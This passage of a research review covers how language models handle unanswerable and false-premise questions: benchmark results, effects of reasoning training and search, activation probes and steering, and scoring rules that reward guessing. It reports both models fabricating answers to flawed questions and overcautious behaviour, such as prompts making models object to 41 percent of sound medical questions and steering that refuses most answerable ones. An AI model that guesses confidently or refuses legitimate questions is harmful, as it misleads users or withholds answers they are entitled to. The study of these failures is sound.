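Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 66 percent of questions, the 70B model on 64 percent and the 405B model on 68 percent. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was close to 1 on most datasets, so these models' main problem was answering too readily.

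### Reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested two chat models that other developers had fine-tuned to write reasoning traces. Each fine-tuned model was worse than the original chat model at noticing when a problem was missing a number.

| Original model | Reasoning version | Abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
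| Qwen 2.5 32B | s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

The falls of 20 and 28 percentage points average 24, the study's headline figure. The training did make both models more accurate on sound questions. When a question was missing information, the models often made it up and solved the resulting problem.

Letting s1.1 reason for longer did not make it abstain more. As the limit on its reasoning trace rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose, but abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another.

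The traces did contain more doubt than the final answers. When the judge read the traces as well, it found more abstentions, but it also flagged more sound questions, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Doubts in a trace therefore carry some information about unanswerable questions, as they do about wrong answers, but using them produces more false alarms. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain, so a confident answer to a flawed question does not prove that the model failed to register the flaw.

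The 24-point drop was measured on only two open models, and it is less clear how far it applies to other reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, an early commercial reasoning model, abstained on 66 percent of questions, close to GPT-4o's 69 percent. Changing o1's reasoning effort made no consistent difference. Tülu 3's last stage of training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered average abstention by only one or two points. Other ways of training a model to reason may reduce abstention less.

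### How firmly the user asserts a presupposition

In 2026, researchers testing widely deployed models found somewhat better results for reasoning. They wrote queries about health, science and general knowledge that presupposed a claim more or less strongly. Reasoning models were 2 to 11 percent more accurate than non-reasoning models, but they still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false presuppositions.

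This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on *AbstentionBench*. Extra reasoning gives a model more chances to recall a fact that exposes a false claim, but recall can't supply a number that the user left out. The earlier comparison also paired each reasoning model with its original version, whereas deployed models may differ in many ways besides reasoning.

The strength of the presupposition continued to affect the reasoning models. In an invented example, a user could ask whether vitamin C cures colds, mention having heard that it does, or ask how many grams to take to cure one. The claim is the same each time, but the last question takes it for granted. A model's failure rate on a benchmark therefore depends partly on how the questions are phrased, and its rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

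The models leave 26 to 42 percent of false presuppositions unchallenged, so hedging can score at most 0.87 at the low end of that range and 0.79 at the high end. It could still be a useful signal, but only if the models express their challenges as doubt and not as plain corrections.

### The cost of looking for false presuppositions

*Cancer-Myth* (2026) tested models on 585 physician-checked questions about cancer that contain false presuppositions. No model corrected more than 43 percent of them. A patient who asks such a question may be deciding on treatment, so a fluent answer that doesn't correct the mistake can do harm.

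With optimized prompts that included a warning about false presuppositions, the share that models corrected rose to 80 percent. However, the models also found false presuppositions in 41 percent of questions that had none.

The value of that trade-off depends on how common flawed questions are. Suppose 26 of every 100 questions contain a false presupposition, as in CREPE, and the rates from *Cancer-Myth* hold. The model would correct about 21 of the 26 flawed questions and wrongly object to about 30 of the 74 sound ones, so most of its objections would be mistaken. If only 10 in 100 questions were flawed, it would correct 8 of them and wrongly object to 37 sound ones, and patients would soon learn to ignore its objections.

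Kirichenko and colleagues also prompted models to question users' incorrect assumptions and to ask for clarification when a question is unclear. The prompt increased abstention without a significant loss of precision. The contrast with *Cancer-Myth* is a reason to measure false alarms on sound questions from the same field as the flawed ones, where a patient's correct belief can look much like a myth.

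### Nonsense questions and newer models

The benchmarks discussed so far mostly tested models that their developers have since replaced. *BullshitBench v2*, which Peter Gostev of the model-comparison company Arena publishes under the username petergpt, is updated more often. Its 100 questions use real terminology but make no sense; 40 are about software and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. The Decoder (2026) quotes one about how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention over the next two quarters.

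Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial challenge or accepted nonsense. A partial challenge points out a problem but still engages with the premise. The table gives the share of replies with clear pushback.

| Model | Clear pushback | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | Arena, before May 2026 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% | Arena, before May 2026 |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67% | Arena, before May 2026 |
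| GPT-5.4 | 48% | Arena, before May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | Arena, before May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 45% | The Decoder, April 25, 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | about 35% | The Decoder, April 25, 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 chat | 34% | *BullshitBench v2*, May 7, 2026 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer flagship models since then, so these figures are for their earlier models, as of spring 2026. According to Arena, OpenAI's models had risen from 12 percent with GPT-4o to 48 percent with GPT-5.4. Google's had risen from 15 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48 percent with Gemini 3 Pro, then fallen to 37 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

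For hedging, the most informative result is the full breakdown of GPT-5.5 chat's 100 replies: 34 clearly rejected the nonsense, 39 partly challenged it and 27 accepted it. Gostev groups the partial challenges with the acceptances because both accommodate the question (AI Engineer, 2026, notes on Gostev's talk). By that standard the model failed 66 times, but a reader would have had some warning in 73 replies. Hedging can score at most 0.87 if partial challenges count as warnings and 0.67 if they do not.

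The grades leave some uncertainty about what the replies contained. Arena puts agreement among the three judges at roughly 80 percent. In a critique also called *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis argues that the benchmark mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a preferred style of response. One reply received the lowest grade even though it noted that a term was non-standard. In a companion piece, *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, Orbis estimates that about 6 percent of the replies graded as accepting nonsense contain wording that shows the model had noticed the problem. At that rate, one or two of GPT-5.5 chat's 27 acceptances would contain a warning that the grade does not reflect.

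Orbis also found that the top-scoring models respond in much the same way. A model's score had a correlation of 0.965 with how often its grades agreed with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 leads Arena's list and is also one of the three judges. A panel without it would make a fairer test, though its dual role does not show that it favors its own replies.

A model can also hedge while accepting a nonsensical question. For example, it might answer that the switch to spaces "may slightly improve" retention. A hedge count would flag this reply, although "may" concerns the size of the effect and the model has missed that the question is absurd. The model would probably hedge the same way about a price cut, which really can affect retention. Such hedges come from the topic, so they would not help separate nonsense from sound questions.

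*BullshitBench v2* has no sound questions, so it cannot test whether high-scoring models also wrongly refuse them, a problem that *Cancer-Myth* exposed.

Arena reports that extended reasoning made detection worse for most model families outside Anthropic's. The page's chart of the effect includes only models that got worse, so it doesn't show how common this was. Unlike in the Llama comparison on *AbstentionBench*, larger models tended to do better. But DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, reached only 13 percent while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, reached 78 percent, so how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than its size.

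### Anthropic's own figures

Companies also report tests of how models handle false premises in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic included such a test in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, 2026. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, Mythos Preview rejected 80.0 percent of the false premises, Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0 percent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7 percent. Opus 4.7, also released in 2026, rejected 77.2 percent.

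Even the best of these models missed one false premise in five. If the replies that missed a false premise contained no warning, hedging could reach an AUROC of at most 0.90 for Mythos Preview and 0.78 for Haiku 4.5. A more capable model raises this limit, but it may also correct false premises more directly, which would make hedge words less useful for detecting them even as its replies improved.

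These percentages are not comparable with those from *BullshitBench v2*. The two tests use different questions, and a false factual premise may be easier or harder to spot than a meaningless technical phrase.

### Search tools

Many chat assistants can search for information before they reply. A search can reveal that a premise is false, but it can also provide material for answering an unanswerable question. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a tool that let them search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

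Xie and colleagues wrote 1,188 questions, half answerable and half unanswerable, and matched the halves for length and meaning. For example, they paired "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with a question about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. Yin and colleagues also chose SelfAware's answerable questions for their similarity to the unanswerable ones, but a simple word-based classifier can still tell most of the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones. Pairs as close as the tiger questions would test hedging well, but Xie and colleagues graded only whether replies were correct or abstained, using much the same broad definition of abstention as *AbstentionBench*.

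Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent but lowered average abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. Abstention fell for all three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Abstention without search | Abstention with search |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% |

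Much of the fall on false premises comes from one small model, the 3-billion-parameter Hermes 3, which dropped from 83.4 to 33.7 percent. The average for the other eight models fell from 67.8 to 64.1 percent. Two large models, Kimi-K2 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, rejected slightly more false premises with search than without. Search therefore seems to harm most models modestly, though it seriously harms a few.

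Missing context was the hardest problem in both conditions. One question, "What is the capital of Georgia?", could mean the country or the US state. A search will find Tbilisi or Atlanta, and either looks like a complete answer. The model then has a source for its reply and even less reason to express doubt.

Searching more made OpenAI's o4-mini worse at abstaining. As Xie and colleagues raised its limit from no searches to 19, its abstention rate kept falling, while its accuracy on answerable questions improved at first and then leveled off. They also varied the model's reasoning effort, but abstention only fell from 46.6 percent at low effort to 45.4 percent at high effort, a difference of about seven questions out of 594.

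Models also abstained more often when the search results contained direct evidence against the question. Such evidence may be hard to find for false presuppositions, because few pages about tigers state that they don't lay eggs. Xie and colleagues also found that unnecessary searching builds up over the turns of a conversation, so single-question tests may understate the problem in long conversations.

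## What internal states show that the wording does not

A model that accepts a false premise often answers without hedging, so counting hedges would miss the flawed question. The model's internal states may still differ from those that a sound question would produce. If they do, a developer could use them to detect the flawed question.

### Probes and directions

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. The activations at the last token of a question can carry information about the whole question before the model starts its reply.

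A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as answerability, from the activations. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect questions that people have labelled answerable or unanswerable.
2. Run the model on each question and record the activations at one layer and one token, often the question's last.
3. Fit a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for unanswerable questions and low for answerable ones.
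4. Test the weights on new questions.

The third step is usually a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability. With *h* for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant,

$$P(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Researchers can compute a difference-of-means direction without such fitting, by averaging the activations for each class of question and subtracting the answerable average from the unanswerable one. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (4, 3) for unanswerable questions and (1, −1) for answerable ones. The direction is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The average unanswerable question then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, and the average answerable one scores −0.2. A new question with activations (2, 3) scores 3.6, which is above the midpoint of 2.3 between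 those two scores, so the method would class it as unanswerable.

Researchers can also add the direction to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. In the example, adding (3, 4) to the average activation for answerable questions gives (4, 3), the average for unanswerable ones. If the model then declines a question it would have answered, the direction affects its behavior. A probe's accuracy cannot show this, because activations can contain information that doesn't influence the reply.

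### Questions that a passage does not answer

Research on answerability probes largely began with *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave three models a passage and a question, and sometimes the passage did not contain the answer. For instance, a passage about Einstein's years in Berlin might not include the date he moved to Princeton. Such questions are unanswerable only from the passage, because they have answers elsewhere.

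For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a probe on 800 questions, using the last layer's activations at the first token of the reply. The table compares the probe with the replies of one model, Flan-UL2. The scores are F1, out of 100, for identifying unanswerable questions. The hint was an instruction on what to do if the passage lacked the answer.

| Dataset | Replies, no hint | Replies with hint | Probe, no hint |
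|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 |

Without the hint, Flan-UL2 seldom declined to answer, yet its activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions well. With the hint, its replies did slightly better than the probe on SQuAD 2.0, slightly worse on Natural Questions, and 11 points worse on MuSiQue. Changing the prompt therefore brought out much of the information missing from the original replies. The hint also lowered the models' scores on answerable questions by about 8 percent on average.

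Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a difference of means instead. They tested Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on four sets of passages and questions, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and for each of several tokens just before the reply, then chose among the candidates by steering. With $p_i$ for the probability that the steered model starts its reply to question *i* with "un", the first token of "unanswerable", the score for a candidate over *K* questions is

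$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}.$$

A score of 0 corresponds to even odds, and a score of 2.2 to a 90 percent probability. The researchers kept the candidate with the highest score and set a threshold for classifying new questions.

The direction reached an F1 of 75.9 to 96.4 percent on the dataset it was derived from. A logistic probe did better on average, by about 3 points for Llama and 5 for Gemma. But on other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions caught fell by an average of 30.2 percent for the probe and 7.4 percent for the direction. A fitted probe can rely on any quirk that separates answerable from unanswerable questions in its training data, and other datasets may lack those quirks. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) similarly reports that answerability judgments trained into a model get worse on unfamiliar data.

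The direction transferred less well to questions without a passage. After resetting the threshold with labelled examples from each dataset, Lavi and colleagues obtained F1 scores of 71 to 79 percent on SelfAware and 59 to 62 percent on CREPE. With the original thresholds, the scores were 46 to 57 percent and 36 to 46 percent. The team also read 100 of the errors on the passage datasets and attributed 53 to the direction and 26 to wrong labels.

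Steering the models by adding the direction at the strongest setting made them decline about 96 percent of all questions, including 95.2 percent of the answerable ones. Subtracting it cut abstention to 19.4 percent on unanswerable questions and 2.0 percent on answerable ones. The direction therefore influences whether these models decline, but that alone doesn't show that it represents answerability, because the team chose it for its ability to produce the word "unanswerable". Better evidence is that it identified more unanswerable questions than the models' own replies did under the same instruction.

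### A direction for expressed doubt

Ji and colleagues looked for a direction in models' activations that corresponds to the doubt expressed in replies. They prompted models to express uncertainty, had a judge model rate the doubt in each reply, and subtracted the average activations for the least doubtful replies from those for the most doubtful. Adding this direction to the activations made new replies more doubtful, and subtracting it made them less so. A direction computed from TriviaQA questions also worked on two other sets of factual questions.

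In all three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, expressed doubt correlated much more weakly with semantic entropy on PopQA than on TriviaQA. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation stayed between 0.49 and 0.71.

Because the two signals differ, combining them helped detect hallucinations. Averaged over three models and three datasets, semantic entropy and expressed doubt each had an AUROC of 0.67, and a classifier using both reached 0.72. The combination beat the better single signal in eight of nine comparisons, though by only about 0.02 on average. The 0.67 for expressed doubt may be higher than the 0.53 for hedge counts on Llama 2 partly because Ji and colleagues counted refusals as not hallucinated, and refusals are easy to recognize from their wording.

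They then used the direction to make models sound less sure when their answers varied in meaning, which semantic entropy measures. They adjusted the model more strongly the further semantic entropy exceeded the doubt expressed in the reply, and not at all if the reply already sounded doubtful enough. A confident hallucination here is a wrong answer that expresses little doubt.

| Model | Confident hallucinations | Refusals | Correct answers |
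|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Confident hallucinations fell by about 30 percent on average, mostly because the models refused more often. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 points but wrong answers overall fell by only 6.7, so the other 3.4 points were answers that were still wrong but now hedged.

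Part of the improvement did not depend on the direction. Pushing the same model's activations in random directions still reduced confident hallucinations from 32.4 to about 28 percent. On TriviaQA, random pushes achieved roughly three-quarters of the reduction. All these questions had answers, so the experiment does not show whether the method would make a model doubt a false presupposition.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) applied two probes to model activations, using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lacked a needed fact or contained a contradiction. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the other predicted whether the model treated it as solvable in its reply. Across seven models, the first had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.87, and the second had one of 0.83 to 0.94. The two probes'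 directions overlapped only partly, with cosines of 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 would mean that they were identical.

Telling the models that a problem might be unsolvable mainly changed the reply probe's output. For Gemma 4 31B, this prompt flipped only the reply probe's verdict on 34.6 percent of the unsolvable problems and only the other probe's verdict on 6.6 percent. This fits the hint's effect on Flan-UL2, whose probe scores barely changed while its replies improved greatly. However, the reply probe had an easier task, because both probes used activations from the whole written solution, including any passage where the model stated its verdict.

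### Right, wrong and unanswerable questions

Wagner asked whether a model's confidence in its answer is a separate signal from the question's answerability. Wagner scored five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 240 to 300 SelfAware questions each, half of them unanswerable, and sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered incorrectly, and those that were unanswerable.

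For every question, Wagner recorded the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the entropy of the first token, and the activations at the last token of the prompt. Wagner then trained logistic classifiers to predict correctness and answerability from either the two probability measures or the activations. Training classifiers on both sources made the comparison fairer than one between a trained probe and a raw confidence score.

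| Source | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Activations | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Measured by AUROC, token probabilities gave some indication of whether an answer was right but little indication of whether the question had one. The activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly. In the three larger models they also predicted correctness well, so information about confidence is present in the activations as well as in the output.

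The average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standardized units, show how the three groups fall on two axes.

| Group | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Answered rightly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from the other two groups but hardly distinguishes wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions, so a single confidence threshold can't separate all three. The answerability score separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones but hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

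Wagner trained a direction without any wrongly answered questions, and it still separated such questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. The training labels are therefore not the reason the answerability score groups right and wrong answers together.

These results don't refute the 2024 finding that hedging beat statistical measures on SelfAware, because Wagner tested neither hedge counts nor semantic entropy. Wagner also asked for answers in a few words and cut replies off at 24 tokens, which left little room for hedges. Both studies found that token probabilities, the only kind of measure they shared, are poor at detecting SelfAware's unanswerable questions.

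### How much the question's wording gives away

A score of 0.99 on SelfAware is less impressive given that Wagner's word-based classifier reached 0.87 without a language model. A probe could therefore also score well by recognizing the genre of a question, such as philosophy or trivia.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this on six newer models with up to 31 billion parameters. Their own word-based classifier did even better on SelfAware, at 0.94. They then removed from the activations everything that the question's words could predict linearly and retrained the probes, which still reached 0.81 to 0.92. Genre therefore explains part of the original score but apparently not all of it, though a linear correction may leave subtler cues behind.

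Wagner tried a different control, using ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. A probe trained on SelfAware separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.76, although the questions share almost no vocabulary with SelfAware's. This result comes from one small model, Gemma 2 2B. Token probabilities did better, at 0.90, because the model was less sure of its answers about invented countries. Output confidence can therefore detect some unanswerable questions, but not those that a model answers fluently.

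It is unclear whether a single signal covers every kind of unanswerable question. Kamiński and colleagues found that probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information (0.77 to 0.97) and between two sets of passages without the answer (0.77 to 0.90). But a SelfAware probe scored near chance on one of the mathematics sets (0.46 to 0.57). After the team removed the wording cues, scores on the same test rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 for three of the six models, so the probe may have failed to transfer partly because it relied on genre.

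Probes were also less reliable in conversations. The team wrote 423 dialogues in which a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time. In three of the four models, probes trained on single questions scored 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and later layers, where they had previously worked best. Probes trained on the dialogues reached about 0.93, but a classifier using only the words of the user's messages reached 0.91. A probe that works on isolated questions therefore can't yet be relied on to detect when a chat assistant has enough information.

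### False presuppositions in CREPE

CREPE is a harder test because its sound and flawed questions come from the same forum. Wagner scored 500 of each kind on all five models.

| Signal | AUROC, range across models |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities, trained classifier | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Words of the question | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43 to 0.67 |
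| SelfAware probe | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| CREPE probe | 0.69 to 0.73 |
| CREPE difference-of-means direction | 0.74 to 0.78 |

The scores are lower than the near-perfect ones on SelfAware, but the activations still contain more information about false presuppositions than any output measure in the table. The simple difference of means outperformed the fitted probe on every model.

An AUROC of 0.78 is too low for a strict filter. When Wagner set a threshold meant to let through at most 15 percent of the questions with false presuppositions, the models could answer only 9 to 27 percent of the sound questions.

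### Using a probe to decide when to check the premise

A weak signal may still be useful if it triggers a correction instead of a refusal. With its ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B disputed none of 120 false presuppositions from CREPE. When Wagner told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it disputed 74 percent of them, but also 57 percent of 120 sound questions. In one case it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

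Wagner next used the probe to select the 35 percent of questions that looked most suspect, and gave only those the premise-checking prompt. Wagner also tested the prompt on the same share of questions chosen at random.

| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B: false / sound disputed | Qwen2.5 7B: false / sound disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Premise-checking prompt for all | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
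| Random gate | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| Probe gate | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

The probe gate made Llama more selective in its objections, but also made it miss more false presuppositions. With equal numbers of sound and flawed questions, the share of objections aimed at a flawed question rises from 56 to 75 percent, which is well short of the tripling of precision that Wagner describes. At CREPE's natural rate of 26 flawed questions in 100, the share would rise from about 31 to 51 percent, so roughly half of the objections would still be to sound questions.

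A model can also dispute the right question without correcting it. An automatic check against CREPE's reference corrections confirmed only 53 percent of Llama's explicit objections to false presuppositions. Some of the rest replaced one error with another, while others may have been valid paraphrases that the check missed.

A probe gate may not be the best simple remedy. Kamiński and colleagues built one that replaced the reply with a fixed refusal, and tested it on a kind of question the probe had not been trained on. Across four models, it raised the share of correct behavior (a right answer or an appropriate refusal) by 15 to 21 percentage points over ordinary replies. But a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary scored 5 to 9 points higher than the gate. The gate's threshold had transferred badly. In the two models the team examined, it flagged at least 94 percent of the mathematics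 problems and none of the SQuAD questions.

The test of Wagner's gate measured corrections on CREPE, while the other test measured refusals on a mixture of datasets. Together, the results suggest that a gate needs labelled examples of the kind of questions it will receive, and that developers should compare it with a good prompt before building it.

### A policy with two thresholds

Wagner also combined the two axes into a filter that lets an answer through only if the answerability score and the model's confidence both exceed their thresholds. Wagner aimed to let through answers to at most 15 percent of unanswerable questions and at most half of the wrong answers, with 90 percent confidence that both limits would hold.

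A separate set of questions served to check the limits. For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter let through none of 41 answers to unanswerable questions. The true rate could still be above zero, so Wagner computed the highest rate *r* at which a result this good would have a 5 percent chance:

$$(1 - r)^{41} = 0.05, \qquad r \approx 0.07.$$

This is safely below 15 percent. The filter also let through 3 of 18 wrong answers, which gives an upper bound of 38 percent on that rate, so it met both limits. On test questions, it kept 75 percent of the right answers, compared with 31 percent for a single confidence threshold.

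Those percentages are based on 16 right answers. The two-threshold filter kept 12 of them, and the single threshold kept 5. A classifier that merged both signals into one score kept 13 and also met the limits, so using two separate thresholds did not improve coverage. Separate thresholds do let a developer set and report the two kinds of error separately.

The filter met both limits on only two of the five models. The results also varied with how Wagner divided the data. Over 100 random divisions, the filter met the limits 68 times for Llama and 18 times for Gemma 2 2B. These tests all used SelfAware, where the questions' wording helps the answerability score, and the same filter would probably do worse on questions with false presuppositions.

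### What steering shows about causes

Slobodkin and colleagues removed the information in Flan-UL2's activations that a linear probe could use to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. The model's F1 for declining the right questions on SQuAD then fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the information influenced whether the model declined. Removing it also lowered the model's exact-match score on answerable questions, from 87.1 to 82.0.

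Confidence also affects whether a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They derived a direction in the model's activations by comparing questions where it was more confident with questions where it was less confident. Steering towards high confidence reduced abstention, and steering towards low confidence increased it. Every question had a correct option, so the result concerns confidence in an answer, not answerability.

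Steering a signal that can be read from a model's activations does not always change how often the model abstains. Xiros and colleagues made Qwen3 4B abstain more by steering, but without a gate, this raised its abstention on solvable problems from about 1 percent to between 60 and 80 percent. The same method had no detectable effect on abstention in Gemma 4 31B or Llama 3.1 8B, even though probes confirmed that the activations had moved.

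Xiros and colleagues' null result may reflect their choice of direction more than the models. They steered along their probes' directions, and a good direction for reading a property can be a poor one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three models. For truthfulness, the direction that best separated true from false answers had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference-of-means direction. The explanation is still uncertain, because the two kinds of direction worked about equally well in two of the three models when Sadeghi and Becker steered towards abstention.

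Steering towards abstention was also least effective against the errors that are hardest to detect from the model's output. On factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker separated "uncertain" errors, which the model repeated in at most two of five samples, from "confident" ones, which it repeated in at least four.

| Model | Extra abstention, uncertain errors | Extra abstention, confident errors |
|---|---|---|
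| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 points | +5 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +30 points | +4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 points | +2 points |

Semantic entropy would already flag many of the uncertain errors, because the model's answers vary. The confident errors are more like answering every time that Einstein preferred a black iPhone. Neither entropy nor a hedge count would detect such errors, and steering removed almost none of them.

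Wagner's and Kamiński and colleagues' results on SelfAware show that activations contain information about answerability. They do not show that the models use it when they reply, because the researchers did not steer their models or erase anything. The CREPE results have the same limit. If a model does not use the information, a developer cannot expect its hedges or corrections to reflect it without further training or an external gate.

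### Access to the activations

A hedge count needs only the text of a reply, but a probe needs the model's activations. Anyone can record these for an open-weight model. For a commercial model, usually only the company that runs it can, so customers cannot build their own probes.

A probe takes little compute for those with access to the model's internal states. It adds one weighted sum to the processing of the question and produces a result before the model writes anything, whereas hedges can be counted only after the reply. Probes can also substitute for slower measures that require sampling several answers. Ji and colleagues trained some to predict semantic entropy and expressed doubt from the question alone. Steering with these predictions cut Llama 3.1 8B's confident hallucinations from 32.4 to about 27 percent, roughly half the reduction achieved with the sampled measures.

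The main drawback of using internal states is the preparation required. Slobodkin and colleagues used 800 labelled questions to train each probe, and Lavi and colleagues used 2,000 to derive each direction and set its threshold. A new model needs a new probe because its activations mean different things, and a new kind of question may need at least a new threshold. A word list works on any model from the start, although its threshold may also need adjusting.

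## Why training rewards guessing, and attempts to change it

A probe can flag a question that a model should decline, but it doesn't change the model's tendency to answer. Changing that tendency requires changing how training rewards answering.

### How a scoring rule makes guessing pay

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average by guessing a random date, and nothing by abstaining.

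Suppose two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The guesser scores higher on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who picks models by their scores will pick the guesser. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but on its grading scale "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

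Their remedy is to deduct points for errors. The test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns an average of

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t},$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* > *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at about 0.67.) A model that is 80 percent sure gains by answering, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. One that is 70 percent sure loses, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. This is Chow's rule again, with the cost of a rejection set at 1 − *t* times the cost of an error.

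The arithmetic shows which behavior scores best, but not whether such scoring causes real models to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues did not test this by training models under both rules. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that RLHF may also push models toward guessing, because human judges prefer confident replies. However, Llama 2's chat versions hedged slightly more than its base versions.

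### When no answer can earn a point

The scoring argument doesn't apply directly to a question with no right answer. Any iPhone color given as an answer scores 0, and so does "I don't know", so a model that recognizes the problem gains nothing by guessing. If errors are penalized at all, it scores higher by abstaining. The formal result in Kalai and colleagues' paper doesn't cover this case because it assumes that some answer would earn the point.

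The same incentive to guess arises when the model can't tell whether the question has an answer. If *s* is the chance that it does, and *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right if so, the guess is right with probability *sp*. Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing raises the expected score whenever *sp* is above zero, however doubtful the question looks. With *t* = 0.75, a model that is 90 percent sure the question has an answer, and 80 percent sure of its own answer if so, should abstain, because 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72, which is below *t*.

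Guessing may also become a habit. If nearly all training questions have answers, the model rarely trains on one where a guess cannot earn a reward. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found after reasoning training.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too simple. It leaves out hedging, omitted details and clarifying questions, and their definition of an error can't handle ambiguous questions. A reply that corrects a false presupposition counts as right only if the grader has listed that correction as the right answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some real questions are inherently unanswerable. A test that measures only accuracy gives a model no credit for recognizing those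 questions.

### What a supervisor can learn from text alone

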